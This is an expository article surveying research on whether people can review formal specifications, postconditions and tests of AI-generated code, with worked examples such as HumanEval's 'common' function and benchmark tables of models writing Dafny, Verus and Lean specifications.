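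Monperrus concludes that the specification is the thing to review and that the code is disposable. He says one engineer can read and audit the 926-word specification in under five minutes, but he doesn't report timing anyone. The paper doesn't give the length of either generated program, so readers can't calculate from it how much shorter the specification is than the code. Monperrus still checked both programs against the specification by hand. His test for a complete specification is to go through each tool call, interaction with an outside service and error condition in the generated code and check whether the specification describes it, which requires someone who knows the code.

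Monperrus gives the length of the specification for Attractor, a coding agent from StrongDM, as 34,900 words. Reading it would take about three hours at the pace he assumes for his own specification, or nearly six at the slower pace implied by his recommended limit of 1,500 words or 15 minutes. StrongDM publishes the specification without an implementation, so there is no official line count to compare it with.

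Measured ratios of AI-written code to specification are much lower than those in Hickey's illustrations. Henniger and colleagues gave two models an 81-line specification for a compressor. Claude's first implementation was 5.5 times as long as the specification, and Astra's was 0.9 times as long.

### When the specification is as long as the code

The smaller unnamed system in the table has about 600 lines of specification for 500 lines of code. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) treats this as the normal case. The post counts the belief that specification documents are simpler than the code among the misconceptions behind generating programs from documents. Its argument applies best to business rules. Suppose a shop charges €5 for delivery, nothing on orders of €50 or more, and always €8 to islands. The code is:

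```
if island: return 8
if order >= 50: return 0
return 5
```

A Dafny postcondition for it is:

```
ensures island ==> fee == 8
ensures !island && order >= 50 ==> fee == 0
ensures !island && order < 50 ==> fee == 5
```

The code and the postcondition are three lines each, but the postcondition's lines are longer. A proof would catch a mistake in copying the rules from one to the other. If the shop also meant to ship large orders to islands for free, both versions are wrong, and an attentive reader would notice the mistake in either one.

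A specification can be shorter than the code only if it can leave out how the program works. Sorting allows this, since a few conditions cover every sorting method, fast or slow. The delivery charge has almost no method to leave out, so a system with hundreds of such rules gains little from restating them in logic notation. The objection is too strong as a general claim, because CertiKOS has more than four lines of code for each line of specification. But seL4's scheduler partly supports it, because adding the priorities that the short version omits reduces the saving.

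Test suites can be far longer than the program they test. In May 2023, SQLite, a widely used database engine, had 155,800 lines of C code and 92,053,100 lines of test code and scripts, 590 times as many. If a person had to read all the tests instead of the program, the compression ratio would be 0.0017.

Most of those lines are probably data that nobody would read individually. One of SQLite's test programs sends 7.2 million queries, with 1.12 gigabytes of test data, to SQLite and four other database engines and checks that they all return the same answers. A reviewer can examine the comparison program and trust the other engines. Another suite, TH3, has 1,055,400 lines of C for 50,362 distinct test cases, so it alone is nearly seven times as long as the database engine.

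SQLite's developers built these suites to find faults, for which more tests are generally better. But a person who approves tests instead of code has to read each extra test. A property-based test or a reference model avoids this problem because a short rule produces millions of cases.

### Whether a line takes longer to read

Comparing line counts also assumes that a line of logic takes as long to read as a line of C. In seL4, 4,900 lines of specification replace 7,500 lines of verified C, so the saving disappears if a line of specification takes about one and a half times as long to read as a line of code.

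The specification should be easier to read than the C code because it describes the kernel with sets, lists and functions instead of pointers and packed data. Klein says these simpler concepts are faster to reason about. The specification is also one third as long as the C code once the proof tool has translated the code into the specification's notation, which expands it to 15,000 lines. But nobody reviewing the kernel would choose to read that translation, and the paper doesn't report how long readers took.

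*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) takes the opposite view. It describes a workflow in which an AI agent returns a program, a specification and a proof, and warns that a formal statement is "also hard to read". The agent therefore supplies tests and a set of certificates to help the person understand the statement. These may well improve the review, but they add to the reading.

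Hickey has designed a readability experiment in which software engineers and AI models will answer questions about five specifications, each written in Lean, in a rival notation and in ordinary mathematical notation. One version will contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory. The experiment compares ways of writing specifications, so even good results would not show whether reading a specification is quicker than reading the code. None of these works reports measured reading times for either, so the ratios above compare only length.

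### Reading again after a change

Most review concerns changes to existing software, and here a specification can save more reading than the ratio for the whole program suggests. Klein reports that the seL4 team repeatedly changed the kernel's low-level code, usually to make it faster, without affecting what a user could observe. Proving the new code correct took work roughly proportional to the size of the change. The specification stayed the same, so anyone who had already approved it had nothing new to read.

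*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* reports a similar result for online banking. One conservation rule and its proof carried over unchanged from a one-time operation to a scheduled one, while the generated code grew substantially. The paper presents this as a case study, not a controlled measurement, and a new feature normally needs some new specification even if an old rule still holds.

Some specifications are less stable. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the short specification, roughly half of them because of bugs in the design or the algorithms. The proof of the C code then exposed 34 restrictions, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers, that the specifications should have made visible to users. A reviewer who approved an early draft would have had to go back to it many times before the proof was finished.

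## How well people judge a specification they did not write

A short specification saves work only if its reader notices when it is wrong. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers notice such errors, and one of its test cases was `common`.

Eighty-six Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, judged ten items each. An item contained a plain-English description of a short function, an implementation that participants were to assume was correct, a postcondition, and usually a comment explaining the postcondition. Participants decided whether the postcondition described the function correctly, rated how completely it did so, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. The 26 functions came from HumanEval, a set of small exercises for measuring how well models write code. For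 each function, the researchers chose one correct and one incorrect postcondition that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for an earlier study.

In the experiment, a postcondition counted as incorrect only if it rejected at least one right answer. Specialists call a specification *sound* if it rejects no correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects every incorrect behaviour. The experiment therefore counted sound postconditions as correct even if they were incomplete.

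Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Programming experience, skill in Python and practice at writing assertions made no detectable difference. The study was designed to examine the comments, and the researchers did not expect the gap in accuracy, so the result is worth replicating, although it is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

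### Two postconditions for `common`

HumanEval's `common` takes lists `l1` and `l2` and returns their shared elements in ascending order without repeats. This was the incorrect postcondition, in which `ret` is the function's result:

```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

It appears to require a sorted list of the shared numbers, each occurring once. But take the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, for which the right result is `[1]`. The expression after the double equals sign goes through `l1` and keeps every element that is also in `l2` and occurs once in the result. Because `l1` contains the number 1 twice, the expression keeps both copies and produces `[1, 1]`. That differs from `[1]`, so the assertion rejects the right answer. Only 10% of the participants who judged this postcondition noticed that it was wrong,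 while 92% accepted the correct one, the widest gap for any function:

```
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))
```

Those 92% were right by the researchers' definition, because this postcondition never rejects a correct result. As a substitute for reading the code, though, it is poor. A function that always returns the empty list passes, since an empty list has no element that could break the rule. (The incorrect postcondition accepts the empty list as well.)

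According to Lahiri, expert reviewers also missed the same loophole in the Dafny version with the one-way "implies", which they had labelled "strong". Automatic checks on the whole collection found three mislabelled and two inconsistent specifications, all of which the reviewers had missed.

Kaufman and colleagues are more hopeful about completeness, concluding that developers understand it intuitively. They compared participants' ratings with a separate measure of how many faulty versions of a function each correct postcondition rejects, and found a correlation of 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The link is real but weak, and a reviewer who relied on intuition would often approve a postcondition that is too loose.

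### Explanations in English

An AI model that writes a postcondition can easily add a comment explaining it. The researchers predicted that such comments would help, but the comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they matched the postcondition exactly. Participants also spent about 20 seconds longer on items with an exact comment than on items with none.

Participants who read comments that left out part of the postcondition were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had no comment, but they were more confident (4.25 against 3.99). The researchers treat that drop in accuracy as anecdotal. The reliable difference in accuracy is between partial comments and exact ones. An incomplete comment makes a formula seem clearer than it is, and a reader who cannot follow the formula cannot tell that the comment is incomplete.

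### What an approval is worth

Suppose an AI model writes 100 specifications and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer with the participants' average accuracy would sort them as follows:

| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 correct specifications | 66.5 | 23.5 |
| 10 incorrect specifications | 5.1 | 4.9 |

The reviewer accepts about 72, of which about 5 are wrong. The share of wrong specifications falls from 10% before review to 7% after it, and the price is 23 or 24 good specifications sent back for no reason. If *w* is the share that is wrong before review, the share after approval is:

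0.51*w* ÷ (0.51*w* + 0.739(1 − *w*))

When half the specifications are wrong before review, 41% of the approved ones are wrong. Review at this level of skill helps a little regardless of how many specifications were wrong at the start, but it can't turn a bad set into a good one.

Requiring two reviewers to accept a specification would lower the 7% to 5% if they made their mistakes independently, but only 49 of the 90 good specifications would pass. The improvement would be smaller with real reviewers, because some specifications mislead nearly everyone. For example, two people reading the incorrect postcondition for `common` would both accept it about four times out of five.

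These figures carry over only roughly to real projects. Half the items in the experiment were wrong, and a reviewer who has just approved nine good specifications in a row may look less closely at the tenth. Participants could also compare the postcondition with a correct implementation, which a person approving a specification before the code exists cannot do. However, that person knows what they want, while the participants were judging someone else's function. The experiment used only single, short functions. Kaufman and colleagues expect worse results on longer programs, but they did not test any. The models that wrote the postconditions are also several generations old. Newer models probably write fewer wrong postconditions, but nobody knows whether the remaining ones are easier or harder to spot.

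### How readers missed the errors

Time was part of it. Participants who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97.

To see how people spent that time, the researchers asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging postconditions for five of the functions. Many compared the description with the postcondition clause by clause, which worked well when a requirement was entirely missing. For example, one function checks whether three numbers are all whole numbers and one of them is the sum of the other two. Its incorrect postcondition left out the whole-number condition, and a participant pointed this out immediately. In the main experiment, 75% had caught this error.

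Comparing clauses fails when every expected clause is present but the clauses combine incorrectly. The incorrect postcondition for `common` mentions sorting, membership of both lists and a count of one, so a reader who checks off requirements finds them all. The paper's opening example has the same kind of fault. Its function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold, and the postcondition compares all pairs `i` and `j` for which `i != j`. That condition is meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but `i` and `j` are values, not positions, so the postcondition skips the two numbers in `[1.0, 1.0]` even though their difference is zero.

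One concrete case exposes either fault, but participants mostly worked through a failing case only after they already had doubts. They worked through one for 18 of the 29 postconditions they judged incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming an earlier suspicion. They seldom worked through a case when a postcondition looked fine. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38.

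Readers can also be too suspicious. For a function that checks whether two strings of brackets balance when joined, only 18% of participants in the main experiment recognised the correct postcondition as correct, though 82% caught the incorrect one. More scepticism alone would therefore not fix the problem, because reviewers would also reject more good specifications.

### Statements about time

The Python postconditions were short and used a language that the participants already knew. Specifications for robots and vehicles often use *signal temporal logic*, a notation for how quantities must behave over time, which is harder. Two formulas show why. In both, `F` means "at some moment in this interval" and `G` means "at every moment in this interval", with times in seconds:

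```
F[0,10] G[0,5] at_flag
G[0,10] F[0,5] at_flag
```

The two formulas differ only in the order of two letters. A robot satisfies the first if it begins a five-second stay at the flag within the first ten seconds. It satisfies the second if, at every moment in those ten seconds, it will be at the flag within the next five. A robot that keeps moving quickly in and out satisfies only the second formula.

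In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, whether sets of such formulas would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, while guessing yes or no at random would score about 50%. Familiarity with formal methods, level of education and whether the specification was valid all had a significant effect on accuracy. Siu and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the common belief that people can readily interpret formal specifications when checking a system.

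The participants had a harder task than the Python programmers, since they had to work out what a whole set of constraints allowed an agent to do. Even so, both experiments cast doubt on the same assumption, one with an unfamiliar notation and the other with a familiar one.

One remedy is to show people what a formula permits. *STL Debugger*, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), generates an example signal that satisfies a given formula, so that the writer can notice behaviour the formula should have excluded. The researchers used it while turning the dangerous traffic situations in a road-safety standard into formulas, and found it useful for correcting their own drafts even though they have backgrounds in logic. This is their experience rather than a measured result, but it suggests that training alone does not remove the need for examples.

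### Approving examples instead of formulas

TiCoder, the tool that asks users about inputs on which candidate programs disagree, uses examples from the start. To choose its questions, it runs every test that the model has written on every candidate. If *P* candidates pass a test and *F* fail it, the test's score is:

min(*P*, *F*) ÷ max(*P*, *F*)

The tool asks the user about the test with the highest score. Suppose that, given the lists `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]`, 50 of 100 candidate versions of `common` return `[2]` and the other 50 return `[2, 2]`. A test that expects `[2]` scores 1, and either answer from the user removes 50 candidates. A test that all 100 candidates pass scores 0, and asking about it would waste the user's time.

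*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 15 people. The paper's table lists six in industry and nine in academia, although Lahiri calls them all professional developers. Each person did three small programming tasks. For each task, they received four faulty programs generated by GPT-3.5 and a correct one added by the researchers, and had to find the correct program or decide that none was correct.

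When participants could read and run all five programs, they chose correctly 40% of the time. When they first accepted or rejected two tests, and the tool removed the programs that disagreed with their answers, their success rate rose to 84% and they reported much less mental effort. When they instead typed the expected output of each test, they reached 64%, which was not significantly better than 40%. Average times fell with the tests, from 328 seconds to 284 and 254, but not by enough to rule out chance.

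The jump from 40% to 84% overstates what approving tests can do by itself, because participants still read the programs that the tests had not ruled out. The researchers had also picked tests that each removed one or two of the faulty programs, which left three or four programs to choose from instead of five. In the task about the largest product of rising numbers, everyone judged the tests correctly, yet two of the people who had typed the outputs still chose a wrong program. Each percentage also rests on only about 15 answers, because each participant used each version of the tool once. The result supports approving tests before reading code, but the experiment had no group that approved tests without reading code.

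Examples do seem easier to judge than formulas, probably because the reader has to imagine less. To judge `common([1, 1, 2], [1, 4]) == [1]`, a reader works out one answer and compares it with the one given, whereas judging a postcondition means searching all possible pairs of lists for an exception that may not exist. People also come up with examples unprompted. One of Fakhoury's participants, puzzled by the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence", asked whether the answer for the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 1 would be 1 times 2 times 4. If a user approves one well-chosen example, a program can run it against the postcondition and find the fault that nine out of ten readers missed.

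People can also misjudge examples, as happened in the task of finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list `[1, 2, 4, 6]`, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test that expected 0 accepted it. When the tool asked participants for the answer without showing it, half gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the model had offered 3, some people might have accepted that too. In another task, all the participants rejected two tests with wrong answers, so people don't approve everything they see, but those mistakes may have been easier to notice.

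A wrong answer also does more harm here than in ordinary review. If the user accepts a test that wrongly expects 3, the tool deletes every correct program, and the user can then succeed only by rejecting all the remaining ones. The researchers recommend letting users skip questions they are unsure about.

TiCoder was also tested on two sets of exercises with a simulated user who always answered correctly. With GPT-4-32k, on the 427 MBPP tasks, one question raised the share of correct first choices from 67% to 82%, and four more questions added only two points. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are upper limits, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first well-chosen example. No experiment has yet given the same people both examples and formulas for the same functions.

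### Reading the code as plain English

Another approach is to translate the whole program into something easier to read. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, built a tool that translates Python into restricted English, mostly by fixed rules. A condition in the code becomes a sentence beginning with "If", and a loop becomes one beginning with "For each". Fixed rules can't skip a step, as a model's summary might, but a model still writes the phrases that explain calls to outside libraries. A model then compares the English with the user's request and asks the user about lines that don't seem to match.

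To measure how many mistakes such a text could reveal, the researchers collected about 200 bugs each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 148 difficult tasks. Two experienced programmers judged that 82% to 83% were visible in the English version. The largest group, nearly half of the visible bugs, came from requests that left something unspecified. For example, a program might silently return a default value where the user expected an error message. But the programmers could see the failed tests and error messages, and unlike a reviewer, they knew that each program had a bug.

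In the published results, the share of correct programs rose from between 29% and 73% to between 65% and 94%, depending on the model and the tasks. However, the users were simulated by a language model that had the correct solution and answered the questions. The study with real people had eight participants, half of them with little programming experience, and eight tasks that GPT-5.4 had failed at first. On the longer tasks, participants got more programs right with the English version than with quicker methods, but it slowed them down on short ones. They also rated it highest for confidence in the code, but this is weak evidence because confidence had no relation to being right in an earlier experiment.

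The method saves less reading than a specification would. On a set of finance tasks, the tool asked an average of 86 questions per program with GPT-5.4, about one for every four lines of code. More than half of the questions led to a correction. The user gets no question about a mismatch that the model does not detect.

### How well people review code

People also make mistakes when they review code, so a team discouraged by these results still has to compare them with that alternative. In the TiCoder experiment, participants who read and ran the code chose the correct program 40% of the time. Two of them wrote their own tests for the underscore task but didn't find an input that exposed the bug.

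That 40% can't be compared directly with the results for postconditions, because choosing one of five programs is harder than answering yes or no. Guessing would give about 20%, so the participants scored a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Kaufman's participants averaged 61% across correct and incorrect postconditions, where guessing gives 50%, so they also scored about a quarter of the way. The comparison is crude because the two groups had different functions and different instructions, but it gives no reason to think that people judge a one-line postcondition much better than they judge a short program.

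The recorded times don't suggest that people judge a postcondition faster than a program. The TiCoder participants spent about 66 seconds on each of the five programs, although some skimmed, while participants in Kaufman's study spent an average of 134 seconds per item. Each item included the description, the implementation and several ratings, so reading the postcondition took only part of that time.

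Specifications could have a larger advantage with complicated code. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues had 385 people review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. Reviewers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. A good specification can be much simpler than the complex code it describes, as with a reference model of a storage system, so reviewing the specification might reduce this effect. Simplicity might not be enough, however, because Kaufman and colleagues found that the complexity of a postcondition did not explain why participants missed the incorrect ones.

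In *test-driven code review*, reviewers read the tests before the code. Spadini and colleagues tested this practice in a controlled experiment in 2019 and found no significant effect on the quality or number of review comments, according to *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026). Their reviewers still read the code afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading the tests could replace reading the code.

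Singh's experiment also tested whether reviewers treat AI-written code more carefully. Some participants saw the revision labelled as a person's work and others saw it labelled as an AI's, but the label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. However, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. Respondents also put less trust in test coverage for AI-written changes. For those changes, 55% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for changes by people. Working through such cases would have exposed the faulty postcondition for `common`, but the programmers who thought aloud mostly did so only once they suspected a mistake.

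## Testing a specification before any code is accepted

A computer can test every specification on concrete cases without an implementation. A postcondition is either true or false for any input paired with any output, wherever the output came from, so a team can test the specification before having a model write the code.

### Right answers and altered answers

The user first collects examples, each pairing an input with an output that the user agrees is right. A program checks that the specification accepts all of them, and if it rejects one, it is not sound. The program then alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects, which measures how complete it is:

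completeness score = altered outputs rejected ÷ altered outputs tried

The Dafny specification of `common` that expert reviewers had labelled "strong" consists of this line and the line that forbids repeats:

```
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (x in a && x in b)
```

The one-way arrow lets the result omit numbers that are in both lists. The two-way version has `<==>` in its place. For the lists `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`, the user agrees that `[2, 3]` is right. The two versions treat that output and four altered ones as follows:

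| Output | One-way version | Two-way version |
|---|---|---|
| `[2, 3]` (approved) | accepts | accepts |
| `[]` | accepts | rejects |
| `[2]` | accepts | rejects |
| `[2, 3, 4]` | rejects | rejects |
| `[3, 2]` | accepts | accepts |

Both versions are sound on this example. The one-way version rejects one altered output out of four, and the two-way version rejects three.

Both versions accept `[3, 2]`, and only the user knows whether they should. If order doesn't matter, `[3, 2]` is another right answer and joins the approved examples, so the two-way version has rejected all three wrong outputs. If the result should be in ascending order, the specification needs another line:

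```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] < result[j]
```

The two-way version then rejects all four. (This line also makes the one about repeats unnecessary, because a list in which every number is larger than the one before it has no repeats.)

What the score shows depends on which altered outputs are tested. Without its line about repeats, the original two-way version still rejects three of the four altered outputs, because none of the four contains a repeat. Adding `[2, 3, 3]` would expose the gap. The user's examples matter just as much. The faulty Python postcondition that nine out of ten participants approved accepts `[2, 3]` for the lists above, and a user whose examples contain no repeats would never find the fault.

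*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) automated the procedure for Dafny, with up to five altered outputs per example. The tool swaps true and false, shifts a whole number by up to 10, changes or adds a character in a text, and drops or inserts an element in a list. The one-way specification scored 0.6 with the tool's alterations and 0.25 with the four outputs in the table, so a score means little without the list of alterations used to compute it. The tool never reorders a list, so using it would not have led to the question about `[3, 2]`.

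On 64 specifications that people had already labelled, the scores mostly agreed with the labels. One exception was the specification for a function that should return the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It was labelled strong, but it only required the result to be at least as large as every difference, so for the list `[1, 4]` it accepts 3 but also 1,000. The soundness check also exposed mistakes in the examples, including one where somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. When a specification rejects an approved example, a person has to check both the specification and the example.

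### Running a formula on an example

A Python assertion can be tested by running it. The Dafny version is harder to test because `forall x` covers infinitely many integers, which a computer cannot try one by one. Lahiri's tool writes a small Dafny program that sets the inputs and result to the example's values, then runs the verifier to try to prove the postcondition. If the proof succeeds, the specification allows that output.

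A failed proof is harder to interpret, because verifiers also fail on true statements. Lahiri argues that if the verifier has just proved the formula for the right output, and fails after only one value has changed, the specification very probably rejects the altered output. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't help when the verifier can't prove the formula for the right output either. That happened with a specification that counts the true values in a list, because the verifier must unfold the definition of counting once for each element.

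Two later projects avoid the problem by running the specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) first tries a proof. If that is inconclusive, it converts the specification into an ordinary Rust function and runs it on the example. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works in Lean and has a model write each postcondition in two forms, one in logic for people to read and one that the computer can run. A proof then shows that the two forms agree on every valid input.

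Both papers, like much of the logic literature, swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete", calling a specification complete if it accepts every right answer.

### Inputs that the specification rules out

Checking outputs is not enough, because many specifications also have a *precondition*, which states what an input must satisfy before the postcondition applies. Suppose a model plans a fast version of `common` that relies on sorted lists, so it adds the precondition that both lists are sorted. Every check in the table gives the same result as before, because `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]` are sorted, but a proof that the code meets this specification would guarantee nothing for an unsorted list such as `[3, 1, 2]`.

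In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition, so every program meets the specification. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small demonstration using the request "return any integer greater than x" and the inputs -1, 0 and 1, each with two right outputs and two wrong ones. With the postcondition *y* > *x* and a precondition that is always false, the specification accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one, but it allowed none of the inputs. With the precondition *x* > 0, it again judged every output correctly, but it allowed only the input 1.

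The minimum check is that at least one input satisfies the precondition, and a tool can often find one automatically. A better check is that every input in the user's examples satisfies it, with untidy inputs included, such as unsorted lists, empty lists and lists with repeated elements.

A precondition can also allow too much. Two AuXSpec researchers reviewed 100 model-written specifications that had passed the automatic checks. Ten were wrong, and all ten lacked a condition on the input, such as a range of permitted values or a guarantee that the answer would fit in 32 bits. This error is less dangerous because it requires the program to handle inputs that will never arrive. A correct program may fail its proof, which wastes effort, but the error doesn't let a wrong program through.

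### Wrong programs and second opinions

A team can also give the verifier a deliberately wrong program. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies the one-way specification of `common`, which shows that the specification is too weak. *KBSpec* (2026) scores specifications of Java programs by planting faults in a correct program and measuring the share of faulty versions that fail verification.

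*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) points out that a specification may reject a wrong program because the specification is right, or because it contradicts itself or requires too much. A specification that no program can meet would reject every wrong program and get a perfect score, so the check also has to include a correct program that the specification must accept.

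Another check is to translate the request twice. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes two AI agents that separately turn the same text into Dafny, and a program that compares the results. The texts were medical eligibility criteria, whose numerical conditions break down into parts that a program can compare one by one. With `common`, one agent might write the one-way arrow and the other the two-way arrow. The empty list would then show the difference, and the user could decide which was right without reading either formula.

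Voting can fail because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HumanEval. The function should return the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or -1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications from one model, eight wrongly allowed -1 for every list and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen a wrong one.

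Their remedy is to make the model write the specification separately in two unfamiliar notations. A program samples several specifications from the model and cuts them into pieces, which each notation uses differently, so the same formula has a different structure in each. The system accepts the specification only if a solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing.

Compared with the best of three simpler methods, including voting, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on HumanEval+ and by 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder problems. On LiveCodeBench, the accepted specifications that passed the check on right answers also rejected 96.2% of faulty programs, compared with 78.3% for the best simpler method. Agreement still doesn't prove that a specification is correct, because both versions can contain the same misreading of a vague request.

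In the last check, a model translates the formal specification back into plain language, and the user or another model compares the result with the request. A faithful translation of the one-way version would be "every number returned is in both lists, and none appears twice". A reader who compares this with the request "return the elements that the lists have in common" can then notice that the specification doesn't require every common element to be returned. The translating model should not see the request, or it may repeat it.

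This is probably the weakest of the checks. English explanations did not make Kaufman's participants significantly more accurate, and a model is not a reliable judge either. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to assess its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but had failed on a concrete test case. Dai and colleagues outperformed three methods, including round-trip verification, an automated check of this kind.

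### How well models write specifications

Almost any current model can write a specification that compiles, but compiling is a weak test. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write Lean specifications for 350 existing tasks in four setups. In one setup, 173 of the 189 specifications for the Verina benchmark compiled, but the test harness recorded no passes on the examples. It recorded 29, 61 and 95 passes out of 189 in the other three.

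Of the 469 specifications that did not pass, 357 failed because of errors in the test harness, and there was too little evidence to show that the other 112 were wrong. The true success rates are therefore probably higher than these figures. A team that builds its own checker can expect some early failures to come from faults in the checker.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. Six models from 2025 or earlier wrote specifications for the 164 HumanEval tasks in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean. A specification counted as good if a model could prove that it accepted every right answer and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. Scores ranged from 1% (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 28% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview). But the best model could prove that expert-written specifications accepted the right answers in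 only 30% of cases, so much of the difficulty lay in the proofs.

Verus-SpecGym gives clearer results because it can run the specifications. It has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each task, the agent receives the problem in English, three sample cases and tools to check its draft, and must write a precondition and a postcondition. Hidden cases then test the precondition on valid and invalid inputs and the postcondition on right and wrong outputs.

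The wrong outputs come from real programs submitted to Codeforces. Once a solution has passed the official tests, other competitors can try to break it with their own inputs. If one succeeds, the benchmark keeps the input and the program's wrong answer. These are real mistakes, which fits Lahiri's argument that altered outputs should look like the mistakes people and models actually make.

| Model | Passes the cases it should accept | Passes all cases |
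|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The middle column shows how specifications fare if the team checks only that they accept valid inputs and right answers. About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that passed this check also accepted an invalid input or a wrong answer. The open models at the bottom lost many points because their specifications often did not compile.

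A model that writes correct code may still write a wrong specification for the same problem. The researchers looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong Verus specification and each input had only one right answer. The model solved 153 of them (82%) in Python. Models know Python far better than Verus, so the comparison overstates the gap between writing code and writing specifications, but unfamiliar notation doesn't fully explain it. In a study cited by Dai and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote its conditions in Python, and only 39.5% of the conditions that rejected no right answer caught every planted fault.

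Wang and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026, although not the newest. They used a set of 300 problems of their own and Verina. The figures are the percentage of problems for which a model produced an acceptable specification:

| Model | Own set, one attempt | Own set, best of four | Verina, one attempt | Verina, one attempt, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7 | 81.3 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
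| Kimi K3 | 43.8 | 83.7 | 69.2 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.4 | 76.7 | 51.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8 | 59.7 | 42.1 | 85.1 |
| AuXSpec, 27 billion parameters | 65.7 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 91.9 |

Making four attempts instead of one helps only if something can pick out the good attempt, and here the examples and a set of language-model judges do that. Showing the model examples in advance also helps, doubling GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Verina. The user then needs other examples to check the result, because the model may have fitted its specification to the ones it saw.

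The last model in the table is a small open model that Wang and colleagues trained for this task. They rewarded it mainly for specifications that accepted the right cases and rejected the wrong ones. With four attempts, it succeeded on 14.3% of their problems before training and 84.3% afterwards.

Many failures are harmless because the compiler catches them. When the researchers built their dataset, models needed 3,852 rounds of repair, and failed test cases caused only 3.1% of them. Most of the rest came from misusing Lean, such as calling a library function that does not exist.

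### An audit of specifications that had passed

All 300 problems in AuXSpec's test set had passed their examples and the language-model judges before a person checked them. One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, then compared every part with the problem description, without help from any model. An error counted only if the reviewer could give a test case that exposed it and a corrected version that worked.

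Of the 300 problems, 22 (7.3%) had errors. The review found 21 of them, and a later attempt to prove an implementation correct found the other. Ten of the errors were in postconditions, three in preconditions and ten in implementations (one problem had two errors).

A separate count covers only errors in the specifications, including those found during attempts to prove that the readable and runnable postconditions agreed. Human review alone found nine of these 14 errors, the proof attempts alone found two, and both methods found the other three. In the nine cases that only human review found, the proof of agreement was valid, but both postconditions contained the same misreading of the problem.

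The reviewer caught 12 of the 14 errors (86%), far better than the 49% that Kaufman's participants managed. But the 14 include only errors that somebody found. The reviewer caught three of the five that the proof attempts exposed, and that 60% may be a fairer estimate, although it rests on five cases.

One of the two errors that the reviewer missed had this form:

```
∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B
```

The postcondition looks like "for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does", but Lean groups it as `(i < n → A) ↔ B`. When i is n or more, the part in brackets is automatically true, so B must be true there too. As a result, no output satisfied the specification. The examples had not caught this because they ran on a separate, executable version of the postcondition.

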